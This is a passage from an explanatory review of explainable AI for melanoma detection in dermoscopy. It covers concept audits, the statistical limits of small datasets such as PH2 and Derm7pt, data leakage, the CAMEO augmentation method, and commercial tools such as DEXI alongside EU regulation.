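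Rahman and colleagues compared the first six ISIC 2020 classifiers with classifiers trained on shuffled labels. After adjustment for the spread of outputs, the real classifiers' mean response was 1.01, about four times the shuffled-label mean of 0.23. But the 95th percentile of the shuffled-label responses was 0.88, so at least one classifier that had not learned to recognize melanoma responded almost as strongly as the real ones did on average. One of the six real classifiers fell below that percentile. The evidence for a pigmentation effect in the group is good, but the same response in a single classifier would be hard to interpret.

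Regression structures also passed this comparison, with a mean of 0.78 against a 95th percentile of 0.43. But only one of the six HAM10000 classifiers responded to them reliably, so the effect may be specific to ISIC 2020.

The pigmentation result agrees with the audit by DeGrave and colleagues, in which darker lesions were the most common difference for all five classifiers. The agreement is more convincing because the two studies used different generators and mostly different classifiers. However, they may not have found the same feature. On the checklist, irregular pigmentation means dark areas of irregular shape or placement, but a lesion can be darker all over without being irregular.

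Rahman and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities with another regression on the changes in the generated pictures. In the six ISIC 2020 classifiers, changes in pigmentation accounted for 0.38 to 1.38 of the increase in output, and changes in average colour for 0.38 to 1.40. The veil, despite its large increase, accounted for at most 0.50. Much of the "pigmentation" effect could therefore be a response to colour, which depends on the lighting as well as the lesion. The regression also explained only 10% to 29% of the variation in the outputs, so the classifiers were probably responding to unmeasured changes.

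### Limits of the audit

A knob's side effects can hide a classifier's response as well as exaggerate it. The vascular knob barely changed the melanoma output of the ISIC 2020 classifiers, with an average effect of 0.29. But the further regression suggested that vessels themselves raised the output by 0.40 to 1.25, and that the knob partly cancelled this increase by changing other criteria, such as weakening the pigment network. A clinician who read only the audit would conclude that these classifiers did not respond to blood vessels.

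The researchers devised this regression, the stricter measure and the adjustment for spread after seeing earlier results, which gave them more freedom to find an analysis that worked. They set their main rules before the relevant runs but did not register them externally, and they reported the rule that failed.

The generated pictures were only 128 pixels wide, with about a third as many pixels as the 224-pixel images most of these classifiers normally receive. The melanoma classifiers separated generated melanomas from generated benign lesions with an AUC of 0.63 to 0.68, compared with 0.87 to 0.91 on real images from ISIC 2020. The generated pictures contained only part of what the classifiers use to recognise real melanomas.

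Knowing what a control classifier was trained to detect also doesn't establish how it detects it. A control trained on pairs that differ in vascular structures may detect the vessels or a reddish tint that accompanies them. The audit would pass in either case if the generator's vascular setting added the same tint.

No dermatologist rated the generated pictures, so the names of the knobs depend on two models trained on Derm7pt. This matters most for the pigment network. Its knob had almost no average effect on the ISIC 2020 classifiers (0.05), although three of the classifiers in DeGrave's audit seemed to respond to atypical networks. Only an atypical network adds points on the checklist, and the model used to assess the pictures could barely distinguish atypical from typical networks on images from another centre. The knob may have increased the amount of typical network, which a good classifier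 should ignore.

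## What small dermoscopy datasets can and cannot establish

Rahman and colleagues used two models instead of dermatologists to label and check their generated images. Both models had learned the checklist criteria from Derm7pt. Few other datasets had labels for these criteria, because dermatologists have to add them image by image. Researchers can collect thousands of diagnoses more easily, because hospitals already have a pathology report for every lesion that surgeons remove.

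### Images with diagnoses and images with criteria

The table shows the public datasets that most of the work on explanations relies on.

| Dataset | Images | Lesions | Melanoma images | Expert labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PH2 | 200 | Up to 200 | 40 | Diagnosis, colours and five of the seven checklist criteria |
| Derm7pt | 1,011 dermoscopic | 1,011 | 252 | Diagnosis and all seven checklist criteria |
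| HAM10000 | 10,015 | 7,470 | 1,113 | Diagnosis |
| Annotated subset of HAM10000 | 3,611 | 1,981 | 1,113 | Diagnosis, 18 criteria and the regions that show them |
| ISIC 2020 | 33,126 | – | 584 | Diagnosis |

Derm7pt's web page, *7-point criteria evaluation Database*, gives a total of over 2,000 images because it also counts ordinary photographs of the same lesions.

Ignoring any overlap between collections, these datasets contain about 44,000 dermoscopic images, of which about 4,800 (one in nine) have criteria labels. Until recently the share was much smaller. Chanda and colleagues (2024) describe an earlier system that used three datasets but could learn criteria from only 1,023 lesions, because only two of the datasets, PH2 and Derm7pt, had annotated concepts. They considered that number sufficient for a proof of concept but too small to cover rare types such as blue nevi, or lesions on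 the face, palms and soles, which have their own criteria.

Other datasets are smaller or have coarser annotations. The ISIC Archive has a collection of 248 images, including 133 melanomas, that 21 experts contributed as examples of specific features. These are useful for teaching, but a detector that recognises a textbook blue-white veil may still miss a faint one. The 2,594 ISIC images that Bissoto's team used have only coarse maps of five structures.

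A larger dataset doesn't always have more images of melanoma. ISIC 2020 has more than three times as many images as HAM10000 but only about half as many of melanoma. Some diagnoses are also less certain than others. Pathologists confirmed the melanomas in PH2 but not most of the nevi, and some diagnoses in HAM10000 are based on a panel's decision or on follow-up.

### Forty melanomas

Suppose that an explainable classifier finds 36 of the 40 melanomas in PH2. Its sensitivity is 90%, but a different 40 melanomas would probably have given a different figure. The Wilson interval estimates which true sensitivities are compatible with the result. If p is the observed share, n is the number of melanomas and z is 1.96 (for a 95% interval), the two limits are

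[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

If a classifier detects 36 of 40 melanomas, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from 77% to 96%, so it might miss as few as one melanoma in 25 or almost one in four. This range accounts only for chance in which lesions ended up in the dataset. It doesn't account for differences between cameras or clinics, because all the images in PH2 come from one Portuguese hospital, which took them with the same instrument at the same magnification.

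Researchers often use five-fold cross-validation to test classifiers on small datasets. They divide the images into five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until each part has served as the test set. In PH2, each part has eight melanomas, so a single miss lowers that part's sensitivity by 12.5 percentage points. Four misses across the five parts could produce sensitivities of 100%, 100%, 87.5%, 87.5% and 75%, and chance alone can easily cause this much variation.

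Patrício, Neves and Teixeira (2023), in *Coherent Concept-based Explanations in Medical Image*, used an even smaller test set. Their concept bottleneck model blacks out the skin around the lesion, predicts eight concepts such as "atypical pigment network", and computes the diagnosis as a weighted sum. It found every melanoma in the PH2 test images, with a specificity of 95%. But there were only 25 test images, and the reported percentages are consistent with 20 nevi and 5 melanomas. The Wilson interval for 5 out of 5 runs from 57% to 100%. On Derm7pt, the best version of the same design found 58 of 101 melanomas, or 57%, so the two results are statistically compatible.

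### Claims that an explainable model matches a plain one

Comparing two classifiers on PH2 is harder still. Suppose that a plain network finds all 40 melanomas and an explainable one finds 36, so the explanations cost ten points of sensitivity. Only four lesions distinguish the two classifiers. If they were really equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance that all four went the same way would be

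2 × (1/2)⁴ = 12.5%

The researchers could truthfully report no significant difference at the usual 5% level. Even if every changed result went in the same direction, the loss would have to reach six melanomas, or 15 percentage points, to be significant. A finding of "no significant difference" on PH2 is therefore compatible with a loss that would matter a great deal to patients.

To support a claim that two classifiers match, researchers would first have to choose the largest loss they would accept, such as three points, and then show that the confidence interval for the difference excludes anything worse. That takes far more melanomas. Estimating a single sensitivity of about 90% to within three points either way requires

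1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.03² ≈ 384 melanomas

The test set in the 2024 study by Chanda and colleagues had 100, too few to settle whether interpretability costs anything.

Patrício and colleagues make the stronger claim that their concept model outperforms plain networks. On PH2, with the background blacked out, one version averaged 96.00% accuracy over three training runs, and the corresponding plain network averaged 94.67%. Each run was tested on the same 25 images, so the concept model got 72 of 75 answers right and the plain network got 71, a difference of one lesion in one run. The paper reports the first result as "96.00 ± 0.00", but the "± 0.00" measures variation between training runs, not how much the result would change with other patients.

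The two models' results on Derm7pt are better evidence. On 320 test images, the concept model reached 85.7% accuracy and the plain network 79.0%, a difference of about 22 lesions. But calling every lesion a nevus would give 68% accuracy on this test set, and the paper doesn't report the plain network's sensitivity. The gain may have come mostly from classifying more nevi correctly, so it doesn't show that the concept model misses fewer melanomas.

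### Rules learned from rare criteria

A dataset of 1,000 images may include only a few that show a particular criterion. If a criterion appears in six training images, five of them melanomas, a decision tree could learn the rule "criterion present → melanoma" with an apparent reliability of 83%. The Wilson interval for 5 out of 6 runs from 44% to 97%, but the rule would look the same on the screen as one based on 500 images.

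Searching through many criteria makes this worse. Suppose that half the training images are melanomas, and that 20 criteria have nothing to do with the diagnosis and appear in four images each. The chance that a given criterion appears only in melanomas is (1/2)⁴, or 1 in 16. The chance that at least one of the 20 does so is

1 − (15/16)²⁰ ≈ 72%

A program that searches a small dataset for the best rule will probably find one that fits the training images perfectly by chance. Showing the count beside each rule ("five of six training images") would at least let a dermatologist see how few images support it.

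Rare criteria are also the hardest to detect. Patrício and colleagues checked whether three versions of their model located the same concepts in the same places, but they had no results for irregular streaks or regression structures, which they attribute to the small number of examples in the data. They also show explanations for two melanomas in which the model predicted regular streaks where experts had recorded irregular ones. Two hand-picked examples are weak evidence, but irregular streaks add a point on the 7-point checklist and regular ones don't, so this kind of error removes evidence of melanoma.

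A large dataset doesn't necessarily help. The rarity of veils in ISIC 2020 spoiled one of Rahman's control classifiers, and for regression structures, the team had too few matched pairs for its second check.

### Leakage

A test shows how a classifier performs on new lesions only if the test images are new to it. Leakage occurs when information about the test images gets into the training.

The clearest risk in these datasets comes from repeated photographs. HAM10000 often has several images of one lesion, and the annotated subset averages 1.8 images per lesion. If researchers randomly assigned 80% of the images to the training set, a test image of a lesion photographed twice would have an 80% chance of having its other photograph in the training set. The network could then get the diagnosis right by recognising the lesion. The criteria it lists would also look accurate, because it would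 already have learned the annotators' labels for that lesion.

Chanda and colleagues guarded against this in 2024 by dividing the data by lesion. They kept one photograph of each of the 200 test lesions and removed any other photographs of those lesions from the remaining data. They say they also removed other lesions from the same patients. But the three sets contain 1,460, 321 and 200 lesions, which add up to all 1,981, so this step can't have removed any. Perhaps none of those patients had another lesion in the subset, or perhaps the data didn't link lesions to patients.

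It matters whether two moles are on the same person, because they then share the surrounding skin and often the camera and lighting. Attia and Mukherjee (2026), in *CAMEO*, call their split of HAM10000 "patient-aware", but they grouped images by lesion number. This keeps photographs of one lesion together but can still separate two lesions from the same patient.

Duplicates across datasets are easier to overlook because the collections have different names. The ISIC Archive includes HAM10000, so Attia and Mukherjee had to exclude all of HAM10000's image numbers when they built an external test set from the archive. Derm7pt and the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy also overlap. Kawahara and colleagues (2018) released Derm7pt with *Seven-Point Checklist and Skin Lesion Classification Using Multitask Multimodal Neural Nets*, which describes 1,011 cases. *Predicting the clinical management of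 skin lesions using deep learning* (Abhishek, Kawahara and Hamarneh, 2021) gives the same number for the Atlas because these are the same cases. Using the Atlas as an "external" test for a model trained on Derm7pt would therefore test it on lesions from its own training data.

Leakage can also happen when researchers make altered copies of the images before dividing them. Suppose they add five rotated copies of each melanoma in PH2, which gives 240 pictures, and then choose 20% of the pictures at random for testing. A test picture would have no other version in the training set only if all five of its other versions also landed in the test set, and the chance of that is about 0.2⁵, or 1 in 3,000. Almost every test picture would therefore show a lesion that was also in the training set, at a different angle. To avoid this, researchers can divide the data first and copy only the training images.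 It is unclear how common the mistake is in dermoscopy research, and readers can rule it out only when a paper gives the order of the steps.

### Internal and external images

Even without leakage, an internal test favors the classifier because the test images come from the same clinics and cameras as the training images. The 2025 study by Chanda and colleagues shows how large this advantage can be. They kept one image per lesion, divided the lesions at random, and set aside all the images from one clinic as an external test. The table gives balanced accuracy with 95% confidence intervals.

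| Classifier | Internal test | External test | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With criteria | 86.5% (83.2–90.0) | 76.9% (71.6–82.1) | −9.6 points |
| Plain ResNet50 | 83.6% (79.3–87.7) | 77.1% (71.8–82.3) | −6.5 points |

On internal images, the classifier with criteria scored 2.9 points higher than the plain network. Chanda and colleagues say it outperformed the plain network, but the intervals overlap considerably and they report no paired test of the difference. The classifier with criteria had no lead on external images.

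These figures give no sign that learning dermatologists' criteria makes a network more reliable at a new clinic, although the external intervals are too wide to exclude a gain or loss of a few points. A benefit seemed plausible because dermatologists use the same criteria in every clinic, so a network that has learned them should depend less on the peculiarities of its training images. There was also only one external clinic, and its lesions may have been unusually hard. Another clinic might have given a much smaller drop, or a larger one.

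The external test covered only the diagnoses. All the criteria labels came from HAM10000, so the external images presumably had none, and nobody could check whether the displayed criteria were still correct on them. The reader study doesn't answer this question either, because its 48 images came from the test set, which was drawn from the same sources as the training images. Dermatologists saw explanations only for the kind of images on which the classifier performed best.

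Performance can drop between datasets with other designs too. A plain ResNet-50 that Rahman and colleagues trained on Derm7pt had an AUC of 0.833 on other Derm7pt images and 0.673 on ISIC 2020. Networks trained on ISIC 2020 reached at least 0.87 on that dataset.

### What augmentation adds

Researchers usually respond to a shortage of images with augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the images they have. This works well for changes that don't affect the diagnosis, such as rotation. A network trained on lesions at every angle is less likely to change its output when a photographer holds the dermatoscope differently.

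Rotating images doesn't add new cases. Turning each of the 40 melanomas in PH2 to eight angles gives 320 pictures of the same 40 tumours. If a blue-whitish veil appears in six of them, the network trains on 48 pictures of six veils, and the copies add no information about how veils vary between patients. Counting copies as cases also gives false precision. The interval for 288 out of 320 runs from 86% to 93%, but the evidence is only 36 out of 40, with an interval from 77% to 96%.

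Other changes can alter the features that the labels describe. If a program shifts the hue of a melanoma image until the blue-white veil looks brown, the image no longer shows a veil but is still labelled "veil present". Blurring can erase the thick lines of an atypical network, and cropping can cut off streaks at the edge of the lesion. Under the ABCD rule, each colour adds half a point, so recolouring can change the score without changing the label.

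Training without varying the colour of images can leave a classifier sensitive to differences in lighting and cameras between clinics. DeGrave's audit found classifiers whose scores changed when the whole image became slightly pinker, and training on recoloured images is an obvious way to reduce that effect. The colour changes need to be large enough to cover the differences between clinics but small enough to preserve a blue-white veil.

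Most augmentation also transforms the whole image, which leaves shortcuts in place. Doctors tend to put a ruler beside lesions that worry them. If rulers appear in 60% of the melanoma images and 20% of the nevus images, rotating every image ten times leaves those percentages unchanged, so the ruler predicts the diagnosis as well as before. This is probably one reason why Bissoto's networks still relied on shortcuts despite augmentation. Augmentation doesn't improve the explanations either. A faithful heat map would mark the ruler at every angle, but an explanation limited to a list of lesion criteria still couldn't include it.

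### Repainting the background

Attia and Mukherjee try to break this link by changing the background and keeping the lesion. CAMEO, which they released in September 2026, uses a network's own heat maps to tell the two apart:

1. They train a plain network on 774 melanoma images and 774 others from HAM10000, and compute heat maps for the training images.
2. They compute each map again after adding noise too faint for a person to see. If the similarity between the maps falls below 0.7 (where 1 means identical), they count the map as unstable.
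3. They combine two kinds of heat map, ignore the upper right corner, where HAM10000's rulers tend to be, and turn the hottest area into a rough outline of the lesion.
4. They keep the pixels inside the outline and replace the rest with textured artificial skin in one of six tones, from very light to deep brown. A new network then trains on the originals and the repainted copies.

An image with a stable map gets one repainted copy in a tone close to the original, while an image with an unstable map gets two copies, with tones drawn from the full range.

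In the second step, 744 of 3,000 heat maps (24.8%) were unstable. This matters beyond CAMEO because a clinician using the network behind these maps would see a noticeably different explanation for about one image in four after an imperceptible change. In 52% of the images, more than 40% of the heat lay near the edge of the picture. The network was 84.8% accurate on a balanced test set of 342 images.

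To test CAMEO, Attia and Mukherjee placed each of 150 lesions on six different backgrounds. The plain network's diagnosis changed in 19.8% of cases and CAMEO's in 5.4%. Across five training runs, repainting the test images lowered the plain network's accuracy by an average of 8.2 points and CAMEO's by 2.1.

The network was trained on images repainted in much the same way as the test images, so some improvement was to be expected. In a control experiment that partly addresses this concern, a network trained with random backgrounds that didn't resemble skin reached 81.6% on the same repainted test images, compared with 81.0% for CAMEO. Varying the background seems to be enough, and Attia and Mukherjee accept that the gain doesn't require realistic skin tones.

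The kind of background still matters, and careless augmentation can be worse than none. An earlier version of the program filled the background with a single flat colour, and accuracy on the repainted test images was 56.4%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Attia and Mukherjee conclude that the flat colour gave the network a new shortcut. Unlike the final version, the earlier one did not repaint both diagnoses equally, so the flat colour may also have served as a label for one of them.

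Whether CAMEO leaves the lesion untouched also depends on the outline. On 2,332 images with expert outlines, the program's outline and the expert's overlapped on an average of 42% of the area covered by either. A simple method that picks out the darkest part of the image reached 55%. Attia and Mukherjee enlarge their outlines to protect the lesion, but where an outline is still too small, the program paints over part of the lesion and keeps the label. The losses would be mostly at the edge, where dermatologists look for irregular streaks.

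The paper describes CAMEO's accuracy on unaltered images as equal to the plain network's. CAMEO classified 286 of 342 correctly and the plain network 290 (P = 0.62). By a rough calculation from that P value, CAMEO's true accuracy could still be four or five percentage points lower. The averages over five training runs are more reassuring, at 83.6% for CAMEO and 82.7% for the plain network.

Few experiments measure how augmentation changes an explanation, and the results of this one are mixed. When the researchers replaced the background with a dark one, the similarity between the heat maps before and after was 0.720 for the plain network and 0.842 for CAMEO, so CAMEO's maps were more stable. But on unaltered images, the share of heat inside the lesion was 55% for the plain network and only 44% for CAMEO, which shows that a map can be stable and still lie mostly outside the lesion. Attia and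 Mukherjee report the drop, yet write elsewhere that CAMEO's attention stays "locked on the lesion".

### Darker skin

HAM10000 comes from clinics in Austria and Australia, and most of its patients have light skin. Attia and Mukherjee tried to sort its test images by skin tone with an automatic colour measurement. They abandoned this because many of the images measured as dark were dark because of shadows, hair or the lesion itself, so they report no accuracy by skin tone for this dataset.

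The study collected 100 images of lesions on darker skin from the ISIC Archive, half of them melanomas. It used the plain network's internal features to separate the 63 images that resembled HAM10000 from the 37 that didn't.

| Network | All 100 images | 63 similar to HAM10000 | Other 37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, balanced training set (1,548 images) | 64.0% | 81.0% | 35% |
| CAMEO | 66.0% | 79.4% | 43% |
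| Plain, full training set (6,998 images) | 82.0% | 85.7% | 76% |

CAMEO's advantage over the balanced plain network is two images out of 100, far too few to support the abstract's claim that the method makes classifiers measurably more fair. On the 63 familiar images it did slightly worse than both plain networks, although the paper's conclusion calls it "comparable to or better". The best result came from the plain network trained on all the available images. Attia and Mukherjee suggest that its larger training set happened to cover more kinds of image. If so, additional real photographs, most of them showing light skin, helped much more than repainted ones.

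They argue that it is unfair to penalise a model for failing on images unlike any in its training data. That helps to explain the errors, but a clinic that used the same filter to decide which images the network may classify would turn away 37% of these dark-skin images, compared with about 7% of the HAM10000 test images.

The test can't show how much of the drop is due to skin tone. The 100 images also came from other clinics and cameras, and Chanda's external test shows that a change of clinic alone can lower the score by several points. Separating the two effects would require light-skin images from the same outside sources, and Attia and Mukherjee did not include any.

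Repainted images can't replace photographs of patients with dark skin. They place lesions from mostly light-skinned people on a dark background, so they test whether the surrounding tone affects a classifier's output. They don't show how a melanoma develops or looks in dark skin, where it may also stand out less. The annotated subset has the same limitation because all its images come from HAM10000, so its labels provide very little evidence about whether a classifier can recognise an atypical pigment network or a blue-whitish veil on dark skin.

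## What products in clinical use show and what has been tested

Commercial classifiers are now trained on larger datasets than the small public ones. Canfield Scientific, an American maker of imaging equipment, trained its DEXI tool (Dermoscopy Explainable Intelligence) on more than 66,000 dermoscopy images. DEXI is part of a system that photographs a patient's whole skin and stores dermoscopic close-ups of individual lesions. DEXI scores each close-up from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning that cancer is more likely. According to HealthDay (2026), it also identifies features that contributed to the score, such as the lesion's asymmetry, border and colour.

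### The Mayo Clinic study

In October 2026, Katherine Holder, Jenny Link and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota published a retrospective study of DEXI in Mayo Clinic Proceedings. They compared DEXI's scores with the pathology results for 261 biopsied lesions from 178 patients. The average score was 2.5 for benign lesions, 6.0 for melanomas and 7.8 for other skin cancers. The researchers suggested a cut-off of 3.0 for choosing between biopsy and monitoring.

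News accounts differ slightly on the sensitivity at that cut-off. A November report by HealthDay (2026) gives 93.7%, while UA.News' *Mayo Clinic researchers assess AI for skin biopsy decisions* and Infobae's *Cómo funciona la herramienta con IA que podría ser clave para detectar cáncer de piel* (2026) give 93.4%. All three give a specificity of 75%. HealthDay also lists 160 benign lesions, 65 non-melanoma cancers and 14 melanomas, which add up to 239 and leave 22 lesions unaccounted for.

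The counts support 93.7%, which is 74 of the 79 listed cancers, because no whole number out of 79 gives 93.4%. The 93.4% figure would fit 85 of 91, so it could come from an analysis that counted 12 of the missing lesions as malignant, or it could be a mistake. The specificity fits 120 of the 160 benign lesions exactly. The researchers probably left the 22 missing lesions out of the accuracy figures, perhaps because they were hard to classify as benign or malignant. These could well have been severely atypical nevi, which UA.News says DEXI assessed less accurately. If so, leaving them out made the results look better.

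The difference between 93.7% and 93.4% amounts to less than one cancer. Based on the listed counts, monitoring every lesion below 3.0 would have avoided 120 biopsies of benign lesions and delayed the diagnosis of five cancers. The types of those five cancers matter much more than the percentage difference, because DEXI could have missed anywhere from none to five of the 14 melanomas. The accounts don't give their types, but the lower average score for melanoma suggests that DEXI has lower confidence in detecting the most dangerous cancer in the study.

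### A cut-off chosen on the test lesions

The researchers appear to have chosen the cut-off and measured its accuracy on the same lesions. Infobae says that they based the cut-off on the difference between the groups' scores, and none of the accounts mentions a second set of lesions. This tends to make a cut-off look better than it is. If two cancers score 3.1 and 3.2, a researcher who can see those scores will prefer a cut-off of 3.0 to one of 3.3, because it catches both and so raises sensitivity by 2.5 percentage points among 79 cancers. In the next 79 patients with cancer, the two nearest scores might be 2.8 and 2.9, and a cut-off of 3.0 would miss both.

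A better test sets the cut-offs beforehand. In *External Validation and Characterization of a Convolutional Neural Network*, Serra-García, Ferrera and colleagues (2026) did this in Barcelona with 423 patients at high risk of melanoma. One of the researchers works for Canfield. In *A Comparison of Skin Lesions’ Diagnoses*, Mevorach, Farcomeni and colleagues (2025) tested DEXI on 302 excised lesions from Modena, Italy, of which 291 had a known type.

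| Study and comparison | Cut-off | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayo Clinic, cancer against benign | 3.0 | 93.7% | 75% |
| Modena, cancer against benign | 3.5 | 93.6% | 70.4% |
| Barcelona, cancer against benign | 2.5 | 89.8% | 84.8% |
| Barcelona, cancer against benign | 3.5 | 81.4% | 90.3% |
| Barcelona, melanoma against nevus | 2.5 | 77.8% | 86.5% |
| Barcelona, melanoma against nevus | 3.5 | 64.1% | 91.8% |

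For all cancers combined, the cut-off of 2.5 performed almost exactly the same in Barcelona as on DEXI's own test set, where sensitivity was 90.0% and specificity 85.0%. This is good evidence that the score also works at another clinic. The melanoma results are more worrying. A cut-off of 3.0 lies between the two in the table, so it would have missed between 26 and 42 of the 117 melanomas.

These were mostly early tumours, 82 of them still confined to the outer layer of skin. One patient, a 49-year-old woman who had already had four melanomas, had a lesion whose border had changed slightly between whole-body photographs. DEXI scored it below 1.5, the lowest of the three cut-offs, but surgeons removed it and found an invasive melanoma 0.3 mm thick. The score doesn't account for a patient's history of melanoma, and a list of features taken from one image couldn't have included the change in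 the border.

Specificity also depends on which benign lesions a study includes. Most of the Barcelona nevi were moles that had stayed stable under observation, and 76% of those scored below 1.5, compared with only 47% of the 262 nevi that surgeons had removed. The removed nevi are more like the lesions that dermatologists are unsure whether to biopsy.

### The features beside the score

All these studies tested the score, not whether the named features faithfully reflect how it is calculated. What is known about the calculation gives some reason to doubt that they do. Mevorach and colleagues describe the score as ten times the combined probability of melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma. If the network assigned these probabilities of 0.35, 0.20 and 0.05, the score would be 6.0. The developers trained the network on images labelled with diagnoses, and the sum has no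 terms for asymmetry, border or colour.

This describes version 2.1, and the Mayo team may have used another. If the team's version worked the same way, the features aren't inputs to the score, unlike the criteria in Chanda's 2024 classifier. They must come from an additional method, which could analyse the network or measure the lesion separately, as MelanomaNet's ABCDE panel does.

It is unclear which kind of method DEXI uses. *Explainable AI in Dermatology*, a poster by Lenoir, Ferrera and colleagues for a 2026 meeting in Vienna, lists heat maps, automatic outlines and comparison with earlier cases for the system that includes DEXI, but no named features. According to a Canfield Scientific brochure, the system's software can search whole-body photographs for lesions by asymmetry and colour. If DEXI displays measurements like these, they may describe the lesion accurately without explaining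 the score DEXI gives it.

Infobae says that the display lets a dermatologist check the reasons for a warning. That is true only if the features it shows actually affect the score, and none of the accounts reports a test of this. One test could even out the colours in images and check whether the score falls more where DEXI lists colour as a reason than where it doesn't.

The accounts also don't report whether the features changed any decisions. A retrospective study of biopsied lesions couldn't have shown this, because the doctors had already made their decisions. Link's comments are about the score. She told Mayo's press office that before the study she would look at a patient's score without knowing exactly what to do with it, and that she can now use it in deciding whether to recommend a biopsy. The cut-off made the score useful to her, which suggests that the list of features had not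 been enough to act on.

DEXI's regulatory status limits the evidence from routine care. Canfield Scientific says that DEXI has a CE mark, which permits its sale in the European Union, and that it is for research use only everywhere else, including the United States, where the Mayo study took place. *Combining Automated Lesion Risk and Change Assessment Improves Melanoma Detection*, an abstract on the company's site, states that clinical studies of such tools lack reporting on their usefulness in real-world settings.

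### What other devices display

Moleanalyzer Pro, the German product whose scores reduced unnecessary excisions in the study Allen and colleagues described, can show a heat map. On its *Moleanalyzer pro* page, the maker, FotoFinder, confirms this only for the online version and says the map helps users see how the program arrived at the score and whether artefacts may have influenced it. That claim is partly reasonable, because heat on a ruler is a good reason to distrust a score, but a map without such heat doesn't rule out a shortcut. Lenoir and colleagues found little public information on whether anyone had validated the product's explanations.

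Their poster also lists "rule-based criteria" among Moleanalyzer Pro's AI and explanation features. FotoFinder describes the 7-point checklist and the ABCD rule as aids to manual evaluation, so the doctor does the scoring. A completed checklist beside an AI score could easily be mistaken for an explanation of that score, but by FotoFinder's description it is the doctor's own separate assessment.

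According to the product's manual, as summarised in *Patients poorly recognize lesions of concern that are malignant melanomas*, the score measures how closely a lesion resembles typical malignant tumours in a database and is not meant to be a decision-making tool. The manual describes scores from 0.0 to 0.2 as uninformative, so a score that low does not justify sending a patient home.

Lenoir and colleagues list DermEngine Visual Search, which retrieves similar-looking cases, and deepLive, which adds heat maps to a microscope-like scan of the skin. They point out that similar cases don't prove what caused a classifier's output. DermaSensor, a device that analyses scattered light instead of a photograph, gives almost no explanation. According to an American regulatory record reproduced by Innolitics, the device shows either "Monitor" or "Investigate Further", the second with a score from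 1 to 10 for similarity to malignant lesions.

*Digital technologies for the detection of melanoma*, a briefing from NICE, the body that assesses medical technology for England's health service, describes a device that measures texture, asymmetry, colour, average gradient and edge irregularity. The device compares each measurement with a reference range and shows "melanoma not excluded" if any falls outside its range. Unlike most of the other devices, it uses an exact rule in fairly familiar terms. It could accurately show a doctor which measurements triggered the warning, but it displays only the verdict.

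### Discharge without a clinician

HealthDay (2026) describes a study that Lucy Thomas of Imperial College London presented at the 2026 European dermatology congress in Vienna. At two hospital sites, a program classified lesions in patients on an urgent skin-cancer pathway. Patients whose lesions it classed as benign could go home without any clinician reviewing the case, so an explanation would have had no clinician to read it. A dermatologist remotely assessed the images of high-risk cases.

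The pathway handled 8,391 patients, and 86% consented to autonomous decisions. The program classed 37% of cases at one site and 32% at the other as suitable for discharge. After exclusions, the actual discharge rates were 31% and 25%. The biopsy rate was between 26% and 29%, compared with 43% in conventional face-to-face care. The researchers estimate that the pathway saved 2,851 hours of clinicians' time. HealthDay doesn't report how patients ended up in each pathway, so differences between the patients could explain part of the gap in biopsies.

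No clinician used an explanation at the discharge step, so even a perfectly faithful one could not have prevented a wrong discharge there. Safety depends on the program's error rate, the image-quality checks before classification, and finding missed cancers later. The report says that false negatives were rare and that no adverse outcomes appeared within the available follow-up, but it gives neither the number of false negatives nor the length of follow-up. The number matters because the discharge rates imply that between about 2,100 and 2,600 people were sent home at this step. If 0.2% of them had cancer, that would be four or five people, and if 2% did, more than 40. The length of follow-up matters because patients sent home don't have a biopsy, so an early melanoma among them might go undetected for years.

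HealthDay doesn't name the program. DERM, made by Skin Analytics, is one product with European permission for this kind of use. It received a CE mark for autonomous detection in February 2025 (Alexander, 2025, *Skin Analytics DERM gets CE mark for autonomous cancer detection*).

### What EU law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions (Articles 13 to 15). These are the decisions covered by Article 22, which are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on the person. The right belongs to the patient, and nothing in those articles obliges a developer to give a dermatologist a heat map or a list of criteria. Papers on reader studies sometimes overstate the law by claiming that it requires every algorithmic decision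 to be interpretable.

A dermatologist's decision will usually fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR if they weigh the DEXI score against other evidence. This is less clear if they simply follow the score. In a 2023 case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision when someone else draws strongly on it. In a 2025 case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court added that the person affected can ask for an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied". A plausible list of features that played no part in the result would presumably not meet that standard.

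DEXI is in Class IIb, the second-highest risk class under the Medical Device Regulation, which mainly covers safety and performance. Makers must provide clinical evidence for a device's intended purpose and tell users about its limits and remaining risks, but they don't have to give a reason for each output. A CE mark is therefore not evidence that the features DEXI names are faithful. The regulation does prohibit misleading claims about what a device does, which could matter for a maker that advertises an untested explanation.

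The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, comes closer to requiring explanations for clinicians. High-risk systems, which include most diagnostic software that needs outside certification, must be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The people overseeing them must be able to guard against automation bias. These duties don't yet apply to medical devices, and the Act doesn't specify how makers should meet them. It also creates a right to an explanation of individual decisions, but only for a separate list of uses, such as credit scoring and recruitment. Devices that are high-risk because of medical-device law aren't on that list.

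The GDPR's requirements are therefore strictest for autonomous discharge. Because the program uses health data, an EU hospital that copied the pathway would normally need each patient's explicit consent or a specific law permitting such decisions. It would also have to offer human review to anyone who contested the result and explain how the program reached it to any patient who asked.
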